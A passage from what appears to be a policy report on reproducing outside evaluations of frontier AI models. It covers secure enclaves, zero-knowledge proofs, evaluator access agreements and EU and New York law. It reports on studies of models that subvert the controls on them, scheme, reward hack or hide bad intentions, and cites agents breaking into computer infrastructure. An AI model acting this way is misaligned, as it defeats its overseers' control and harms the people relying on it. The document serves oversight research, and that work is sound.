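An enclave still requires trust. Trask and colleagues explain that, if the approved software is sound, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees. Outsiders can't inspect the chip's lowest-level software because it is secret, but it is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to single out one evaluator. A mistake could be as damaging as collusion, because anyone who stole the secrets behind the chip maker's signatures could make a fake enclave look genuine.

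In the August pilot, Google both owned the model and provided the cloud service. AVERI and Singapore's institute therefore relied on Intel and NVIDIA, which sell chips to Google, not to help it read their prompts. The chip makers probably wouldn't, since their business would suffer badly if they were caught. But an institute testing a foreign company's model might reasonably ask whether a government could force the chip maker to help.

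Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in secure hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety benchmarks in enclaves, cites a practical attack called BadRAM and acknowledges that its method still depends on hardware providers. According to Irregular, the research organisation RAND has strongly recommended confidential computing for models that need its two highest levels of security. RAND's conditions include protection against physical attacks and an audit of the code in the enclave. The 2025 white paper by Anthropic and Irregular (then called Pattern Labs) adds that a badly protected backup of the weights would defeat the purpose.

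A side channel leaks information through something other than the program's output, such as timing. Refusals are usually short, so someone who can see how long a GPU is busy with each question might guess how many questions the model refused. The enclave can hide the difference by making every question take the same time, but that wastes computing power.

Timing becomes a bigger problem with large models. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill 25 of the GPUs used in the August pilot. The GPUs constantly send each other data, and the pattern of those messages could reveal part of the architecture even if nobody can read them. The team behind the 2024 trial left this problem for later research, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic excluded the links between GPUs from their white paper. The problem didn't arise in the August pilot, which used a single GPU.

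Speed in ordinary use is less of an obstacle. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, claims that confidential computing has minimal overhead on its newer Blackwell generation. Tinfoil's figure for GLM-5.1 in ordinary use is broadly consistent with that claim.

### Agents need a way out

Question sets suit enclaves because they need only text input and output. An agent, however, may need to search the web, install software or attack a simulated network. Trask and colleagues' method for hidden code forbids any function that sends data out, so a test that needs the internet would break that rule. Even an ordinary web search could reveal a private question to the search engine's operator.

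A team could put saved web pages and the simulated network inside the enclave. That adds a lot of code for both sides to inspect, and a cyber test includes deliberately vulnerable machines. If a vulnerable machine shared an enclave with the grading program, the model might break in and read the answers. Running the model and the simulated network in separate enclaves would be safer, with a single, fully logged connection between them for commands and results.

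Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain advanced models in cyber tests. They write that if a model altered its harness or weights, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the hashes they describe are calculated as the software loads, so they might not reveal a later change to a running program. Agents also change files in their normal work, so the system can't stop at every change.

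Enclaves are better at blocking outside access than at containing a model. If Anthropic and Irregular had mistakenly approved a set-up with an internet connection, an attestation would have confirmed that the set-up was running as approved.

### Proof without trusting a chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer would first publish a commitment, which works much like a hash, to the model's weights. It would then run the model and produce a proof that a particular answer came from those weights. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

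The developer has to read the question to run the model, so this method doesn't protect the evaluator's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues make the same criticism of two earlier proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs, which assume that the model's owner can see the whole audit. Homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data it can't read, could in principle hide the questions from the developer, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it wasn't yet practical for models of this size.

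Making the proofs is also slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the zkLLM system on Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards. Proving one run took 388 seconds, while checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a different system running on ordinary processors needed almost nine minutes for the largest of three GPT-2 models with a text of 16 tokens. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof into small pieces covering different parts of the model, and finds that the main bottleneck is attention, the part that relates each token to the others.

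The time needed to generate proofs is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by how many picoseconds (trillionths of a second) they need per parameter per token. zkLLM needs about 30, while a newer system, FlashProve, needs 0.56 for each parameter the model actually uses, though on a faster GPU. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, one GPU would need about nine minutes to prove a 10,000-token transcript at FlashProve's rate and more than eight hours at zkLLM's. Proving a thousand such transcripts at FlashProve's rate would take one GPU six and a half days.

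A single GPU is still far too slow for long agent tests. The invented cyber test from the manifest has 300 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, which would take about 27 years at the same rate. A thousand GPUs could do it in ten days, but even that estimate is optimistic, because FlashProve's figure comes from texts of 1,024 tokens and attention takes more computation per token in longer texts.

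The systems also prove different things. zkLLM hides the weights but approximates some of the model's functions, so it proves a slightly different calculation from the model's normal one, which matters for an exact rerun. Sable's own method reproduces every rounding step but doesn't yet hide the weights. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* avoids most of the computation needed for a proof by revealing a small part of the model's calculation for checking. It takes milliseconds, but each proof reveals some of the weights.

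A developer could make full proofs practical by proving only a random sample of transcripts. It would first publish hashes of all 1,000 transcripts. The second team would then pick 20 at random, and the developer would prove those in about three hours at FlashProve's rate. If the developer had forged 10% of the transcripts, the team would have an 88% chance of catching at least one. The developer would also have to commit to its random seeds before the run, or it could generate many genuine answers to each question and keep only the weakest.

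## Who gets access today, and on what terms?

Even a perfect enclave requires a developer willing to put its model inside. Outside teams currently test closed models mostly under voluntary agreements with varying terms. Some teams get access to a model for a few days before release, and others have recently been invited to work inside the companies for months. The clauses on confidentiality, publication and later access largely determine whether anyone could repeat their tests.

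### Government institutes

UK AISI and CAISI work with OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily. According to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, both companies gave it in-depth access to their models, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. From May 2025, UK AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 weekly, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarizes an OpenAI post.

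In that kind of work, the institute looks for ways past the safeguards, the company repairs the safeguards, and the institute tries again on the changed system. This makes the product safer, but unlike in a frozen test, a team that repeated the May attempts in September would be testing a different system.

The institutes also measure what models can do, and UK AISI can publish at least some of its results, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's post about OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't mention classified testing, who may redact the institute's findings, who pays for the computing, or whether the institute can test an old model again.

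The US government tests models in classified settings, as NNSA did with Claude. In those tests, the government rather than the developer decides who sees the results.

### Evaluators under contract

Private evaluators usually sign a contract with the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from several of these contracts and describes what the evaluators received.

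OpenAI gave outside teams early checkpoints of GPT-5, and the teams working on biology and hacking tested versions with and without safeguards. Some teams could read the model's written reasoning. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to retain data from the tests, which helps an evaluator keep its questions private. Evaluators get models intended for release by default and helpful-only versions when a test requires them.

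OpenAI also invited experts to try their own biological scenarios, from start to finish, on a helpful-only model. The experts then judged how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. A second panel would bring different scenarios, so it could replicate this exercise but not reproduce it.

OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, rather than repeat the work. The company had given the model extra training in dangerous skills to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. It chose a review because few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure for such training. Over several weeks, the assessors received test transcripts and details of the training. They recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others.

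This was a sensible use of a few experts, who could tell OpenAI before the final run that its method was too weak. But reviewers who don't run the tests themselves can easily miss a badly configured server. This is less serious for gpt-oss than for a closed model, because anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and try to reproduce the tests.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either in money or by covering the cost of using the model, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results.

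The contract excerpts are much stricter about publication. An evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contract treats every output of an unreleased model, version or snapshot as OpenAI's confidential information. Results from an early checkpoint therefore appear to stay confidential even if OpenAI releases a later checkpoint under the same name. Helpful-only models normally never go on sale, so transcripts from the most informative biology tests would stay confidential too.

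The evaluator also promises not to disclose confidential information or use it for anything except its work for OpenAI, so it couldn't pass its transcripts to a second team for rescoring without OpenAI's permission. The terms of the agreement are confidential too, although OpenAI has published some of them.

One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. It uses different names for the parties, so it may come from a different contract. The time limit is good for science, but it could be dangerous when applied to hazardous outputs. A working answer to a biology question isn't obviously a trade secret, and it may be just as harmful two years later. Unless other clauses deal with this, hazardous outputs need a separate confidentiality clause that lasts until someone reviews the danger.

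METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. METR examined whether the model could speed up AI research, but stated that it hadn't assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether it follows its intended goals and constraints.

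Developers can make older versions available when they want a comparison. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment, published in July 2026, that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with checkpoints from before its release. Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. So developers can manage the practical obstacles to serving an old checkpoint, at least while a contract is running.

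### From a September pledge to a November pilot

Until autumn 2026, most evaluators worked from outside the AI companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same with "employee-like access".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed later that month. AI companies signed it voluntarily, and President Trump called it "morally binding". It is one page long, and CNBC (2026) reports that it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It left open who would pay the evaluators, what they would see, and whom they would report to. (State and federal proposals for compulsory audits are a separate matter.)

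OpenAI announced its embedded pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company says the pilots support its commitments under the Accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). That is a firmer commitment than the encouragement CNBC describes.

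All four pilots are mainly about how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice bad behaviour. None sets out to repeat a biology or hacking test. Their terms still matter for reproduction because they show how much a leading developer will currently let outsiders see and publish.

### Apollo's four months

Apollo's agreement is the one with the most published detail. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the company describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. OpenAI has broken this down into four claims for Apollo to assess:

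- Training didn't give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. Each will cover methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo couldn't assess.

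According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the team's access will include relevant code and datasets, records from reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and the ability to send prompts to intermediate checkpoints. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data simply because they are unfavourable.

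A similar rule applies to publication. Apollo says OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to a statement Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can judge them.

This protection is useful, but a finding can easily be both unfavourable and confidential. Suppose Apollo found that a particular training method had taught a model to hide its mistakes. The finding would embarrass OpenAI, and the method might also be a trade secret. OpenAI could legitimately redact the method, and readers would then have to take Apollo's word that it caused the behaviour. This problem would be more common in biology tests, because the transcripts that most embarrass the developer are often too dangerous to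 publish.

Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called a company attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

An engineer might mention that one of the filters was still on during a capability test that was supposed to run without any, which could explain a low score. If the evaluator has access to the server logs, it could check them and publish the findings. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for a company attestation. If OpenAI refused, reporting the refusal would warn readers that something about the filters was in doubt, though a vague report might not tell them what.

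Apollo calls its right to describe these limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. It is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because a redacted report can mislead readers who don't know what is missing. Describing the limits should make that less likely, but it doesn't give a second team anything to rerun.

By early December, Apollo had publicly complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, also thought the limits might prevent a definitive finding. If so, Apollo will need the right to report unanswered questions sooner than it might have hoped.

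### Transluce, METR and Goodfire

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests, safety documents, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. It may also run some of its own tests.

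Because of those old transcripts, Transluce's pilot is the closest of the four to the checks this subject requires. With the grading rules and enough transcripts from one test, the team could reanalyse that test's results. Transluce hasn't said it will do this, and is mainly asking how well the tests capture the behaviour they are meant to measure.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how these decisions affected the conclusions. This is a good rule for any evaluation because a refusal, such as declining to share a harness, would then appear in the report.

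Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

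The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. If the worst behaviour appeared only in one of those models, the public report would omit it. The Safety and Security Committee, which has some authority over OpenAI, will receive the complete report, but outside scientists couldn't challenge or retest the finding.

METR's main task is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date for bad behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run, and OpenAI will let it sample relevant checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring systems but haven't settled its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work on the training run is narrower than the broad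 survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

Goodfire studies what happens inside models while they work. Its researchers will monitor training runs, help fix unwanted behaviour, and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that helps repair a training run is not in a good position to judge the result independently.

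### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's first named partner was Accenture, a much larger company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, announced that Faculty, the consulting firm's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

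On paper, Anthropic's embedded evaluators have broader access than anything in OpenAI's pilots. Anthropic says their access is comparable to an employee's and lets them watch models during training, follow decisions about those models, and speak directly to staff. They can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

But Anthropic described these as general features of embedded evaluation. It acknowledged that many details were still unsettled and that nobody has set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The announcement therefore describes what Anthropic is aiming for, unlike the terms that the evaluators Apollo and Transluce actually got from OpenAI.

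Anthropic's deal with Accenture is not exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic plans to work with other evaluators, and Accenture plans to work with other developers. METR's researchers now have similar access at Anthropic, but their report is heavily redacted, so broad access doesn't guarantee a full public account.

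The table compares the arrangements on the same points. A dash marks a point on which no published term turned up.

| | OpenAI's pre-release contracts | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Faculty at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Early checkpoints, and helpful-only versions when a test requires them | Agreed models and training checkpoints | A handful, including at least one internal-only model | Checkpoints from one large training run | Anthropic's models, possibly during training |
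| Safeguards off? | Yes, for some biology and cyber tests | – | – | – | – |
| How long | Often days or weeks | Four months | Six weeks | – | – |
| Who pays | OpenAI offers payment | – | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Anthropic |
| Who may redact | OpenAI | OpenAI, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI | – | – |
| What the evaluator may publish | Whatever OpenAI approves | Two reports | One report, on released models only | – | – |
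| Rerun by a second team | – | – | – | – | – |

Safeguards can change the result of a test. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to break into computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the set-up used for the public version of ChatGPT. Two honest teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one tested the internal set-up and the other tested the public one. Embedded evaluators should state which set-up they tested, even if they can't publish much else.

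### How close is this to being an employee?

OpenAI's announcement disappointed many AI safety researchers. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's researchers can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

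Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. This also matters for capability tests, where the manifest might list every file correctly, but only someone who was there may remember that the team abandoned an earlier run because the score looked too high.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what outsiders investigate, or set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Different terms are partly reasonable, because someone studying a training run needs different files from someone reviewing a set of tests. But they make the results harder to compare and allow a company to give the least access to the evaluator it fears most, though there's no evidence that OpenAI did that.

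Mowshowitz adds that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the pilots and thinks the partners are credible and the questions worth asking.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally.

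Those answers are reasonable for a first pilot, but they don't rebut the main complaint. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements and supports the project, wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Judging by the published terms, OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's September promise.

The pilots still give outside researchers much more time than they had before. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on site. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days and that two more invitations brought the total to six days, or at most 18 person-days. Apollo's team of six will have about 500 person-days if it works full time for four months.

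Evaluators are constrained by the volume of material as well as by time. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Giving an evaluator a million transcripts doesn't help much if its staff can read only a thousand, so a contract should provide for enough people and computing power in addition to access.

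### The October dismissals

In October 2026, between the pledge and the pilots, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. It told CNBC that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising the contracts.

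Nobody outside the company can easily judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared, with whom, and what the rules said. The accounts may also overlap, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know.

According to Mowshowitz, all three had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack and regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access that the promise should already have covered. He also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. He has an obvious grievance, but his account of the negotiations fits the terms OpenAI later published.

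Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees cautious. Someone who notices a mistake in a published test may not report it to an evaluator if they aren't sure the conversation is allowed. A written rule would help more than a general assurance. In it, the company could name the evaluators, list the subjects any employee may discuss with them, and promise not to punish good-faith conversations on those subjects. Employees would still have no right to hand over a hazardous transcript, but they could tell a cleared person where to find it.

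### Who can afford to be independent?

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on conflicts of interest, asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports the letter's minimum conditions. Evaluators shouldn't be owned or governed by leading AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept any reward that depends on their findings.

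Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. Tom's Guide reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. If Faculty, which is part of Accenture, published a damaging report about Claude, it could hurt sales in another part of the company. Faculty's staff may be honest, but readers can't measure how much that pressure affects them.

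The letter doesn't rule out payment by the developer. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly because of its "importance and urgency", but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on results, which on its face would meet the letter's condition.

A fixed fee can still influence an evaluator that hopes for another contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, worries that evaluators who depend on the big developers for revenue will start to approve things to keep them happy. Freedman has an interest in making this argument, because Fathom promotes government-licensed evaluators, but the worry is common in auditing.

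METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August it announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing company money removes the clearest conflict of interest, but evaluators, developers and donors often know one another, and METR still needs the companies' permission to test their unreleased models.

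The two sides also have very unequal resources. If Accenture and Anthropic spread their planned investment evenly, they would together spend at least $400 million a year, though some of that may fund work for other developers. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If only large consulting firms can afford to work inside AI companies, the field will have fewer evaluators free of other business interests. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has separately warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

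Reproductions may be especially hard to fund. A developer has little commercial reason to pay someone to check a result it already has, and a donor may prefer a new test to an old one. A pooled fund could set aside a fixed share, perhaps 10%, for rerunning earlier tests. Someone other than the developer would have to choose which results to check and which team checks them, because a developer could otherwise volunteer only the results it was sure of.

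### After the evaluators leave

We found no arrangement that gives an outside team continuing access to a frozen checkpoint after its assessment ends, and no published terms that let a second team rerun the first team's test. Private agreements may contain such terms, and the government institutes' continuing relationships with developers might make a rerun possible in practice, but a team planning a reproduction could not rely on either.

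The closest plan to independent reproduction on frozen models is a follow-up by OpenAI and Transluce, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027. It would give Transluce broader access and information about how test results influence release decisions, but the plan mentions testing additional models, not retesting the earlier ones. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its released models would help only if the company also let others use them.

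An idea that Apollo Research published four months before its pilot could fill much of the gap. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should study models during training, because a model might learn to hide bad intentions before the final version exists. It suggests, among other things, that an evaluator send the developer a fixed set of tests. The developer would run them on its own checkpoints and return the transcripts.

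Apollo would prefer to test the checkpoints directly, because investigators often want to change their questions after seeing the first answers. For an exact rerun, though, the second team needs a fixed set of tests. The weights stay with the developer, and the team doesn't need to work at the developer's office or use a company laptop. Apollo thinks developers could start doing this right away.

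The developer would run the test itself, so a suspicious second team would want to check which weights the developer used and how many times it ran them. A witness on site or an enclave could provide that check. The developer would also have to run someone else's code inside its own systems, and Apollo suggests scanning the code for problems first.

Apollo also points out that old training runs are less commercially sensitive than current ones. The same is true of old checkpoints, so a developer that refuses to give a second team access before release might reasonably grant it a year later.

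A short contract clause could deal with this. The developer would promise to keep the exact tested checkpoint, with its harness and settings, for two years after the report, and to allow at least one rerun by a team that the original evaluator doesn't control. The clause should also let the original evaluator share its transcripts with the second team's cleared graders without asking the developer again, because by then the developer may have a reason to refuse.

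## What does the law require?

A contract clause protects a rerun only if the developer agrees to it. A law could impose the same terms on every developer, but lawmakers have so far focused on access and reporting. The EU can force a developer to give testers chosen by the European Commission access to its model, while New York and California require developers to publish summaries of their tests. None of these laws requires a developer to keep the tested model. New York also dropped a provision that would have required test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

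### Testers sent by the Commission

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, lets the Commission's AI Office test general-purpose models itself. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows testing to check whether a developer is obeying the Act, if documents haven't settled the question, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

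The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers ask for things including source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. Testers can get all the access the developer's employees have, and more. The developer must also remove technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation, such as a rate limit that allowed ten attempts when the team needed 160.

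The Commission may require the developer to stop logging the testers' work, which would help keep their questions private. The testers should then keep their own log, or nobody could check later how many times they ran the test.

These terms are much stronger than those OpenAI gave its embedded evaluators, but only the Commission can invoke them. A university team that doubts a published result has no right under Article 92 to access the model. It could raise its doubts with the AI Office or with the Act's panel of independent scientists, whose formal warning can prompt an investigation.

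When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. But many of the most experienced evaluators have one, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence from the industry.

The regulation doesn't require a second team to repeat the first team's test, or the developer to keep the model afterwards. The Commission could perhaps name a particular checkpoint in its request and make continued storage a condition of access. A developer might object that the regulation contains nothing about storage.

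The confidentiality rules mostly concern business secrets. If the Commission moves towards a fine, it normally has to show its unredacted file to a few named lawyers and technical experts from outside the developer, possibly only on the Commission's premises. Similar restrictions would suit hazardous transcripts. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if the harm disclosure would do to whoever submitted it outweighs the developer's right to defend itself. But that test doesn't consider harm to the public, who would be at risk if a model's dangerous answer about biology were disclosed. The AI Act's general confidentiality rule does cover public and national security, but a specific rule for hazardous outputs would be safer.

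### A code that companies can choose to follow

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and document the testing, but it gives little detail. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, is more specific. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to in 2025. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and signing isn't conclusive evidence that they do.

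Signatory companies promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, with two exceptions. They can skip outside testing if the model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed as safe. They can also skip it if they search early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

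The evaluators should get "adequate" access, including a helpful-only version of the model where appropriate, past test results, and enough computing power for reruns. Charnock and colleagues say the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means. It accepts "best practices", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, and they match these to their three access levels. If they are right, a company could sometimes satisfy the Code with the lowest level, AL1, which isn't enough to repeat many tests.

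After release, signatories promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. This is a strong commitment on helpful-only models, but it applies only during a monitoring period that ends when the company retires the model. It also applies to the versions that correspond to the product on sale, which may differ from the checkpoint that produced a disputed result.

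The Code explicitly requires tests to be reproducible, and its definition of reproducibility is close to the National Academies'. A company can demonstrate reproducibility through a successful independent reproduction, through peer review, or by giving the AI Office enough of its data, code and settings. The Code's examples of what to hand over don't include the model's weights. A company could therefore meet the requirement without anyone rerunning the test.

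A failed reproduction could still have consequences. If new evidence suggests that a risk assessment is materially inaccurate, the company has to update its report to the AI Office. It could also affect other models. Suppose a company skipped outside testing of three models because they scored no higher than an older one, and a second team then showed that the older one was more dangerous than previously thought. If the older model no longer counted as safe, the company would have six months to find another suitable model for comparison or give the three models the full assessment.

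### Ten years of records

Under the European Commission's Code, companies must keep a detailed description of their tests for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They also promise to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. In the invented biology test described earlier, 82 of the 1,000 transcripts were real successes, so there is about a 65% chance that five random transcripts would include none of them. The company must also supply any transcript that is important for understanding a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

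The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. An American company could presumably leave out an answer that counted as Restricted Data, the US category for nuclear secrets, but it might have to send the AI Office a dangerous answer about biology. The Code allows for a secure channel, but the AI Office would also need rules on which staff could open the file.

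The public gets much less information. Companies publish a summary only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove details to protect their safeguards and commercial secrets.

A developer can delete a model long before it can discard the records of its tests. The Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or "securely delete" them, so it accepts deletion. If a company released a model in January 2027, then retired it and deleted the weights two years later, it would have to keep its description of the tests until 2037. The Commission normally has five years to fine a developer for misconduct, but some steps in an investigation restart that period, up to a total of ten years. A dispute about the original tests could therefore also last until 2037, and nobody could rerun them for the last eight years. Anthropic's promise to preserve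 its released models would avoid this problem, but it is voluntary.

### The clause New York dropped

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came closer to requiring repeatable tests. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, developers would have had to record tests and results, where reasonably possible, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. They would also have had to keep those records until five years after they stopped deploying the model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar clause.

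Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier version and omits its replication clause from the transparency requirements. That clause covered only records, so even with full instructions for repeating a test, a second team might have had no model to run it on.

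Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement covers the transcripts behind a summary only if the developer included them in the document.

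Two less obvious provisions could help with reproduction. Under the first, giving a model to an outside team mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can share a helpful-only model with a second team without publishing a release report.

The other makes developers follow their own frameworks. If a company wrote in its framework that it would keep every tested checkpoint for two years and allow one rerun, breaking that promise could cost it up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The state's attorney general would have to bring the case, since the Act gives evaluators no right to sue. The company could also remove the promise if it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Still, the requirement gives a voluntary commitment some legal force, and a company could make one without waiting for a new law.

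### California, Illinois and Congress

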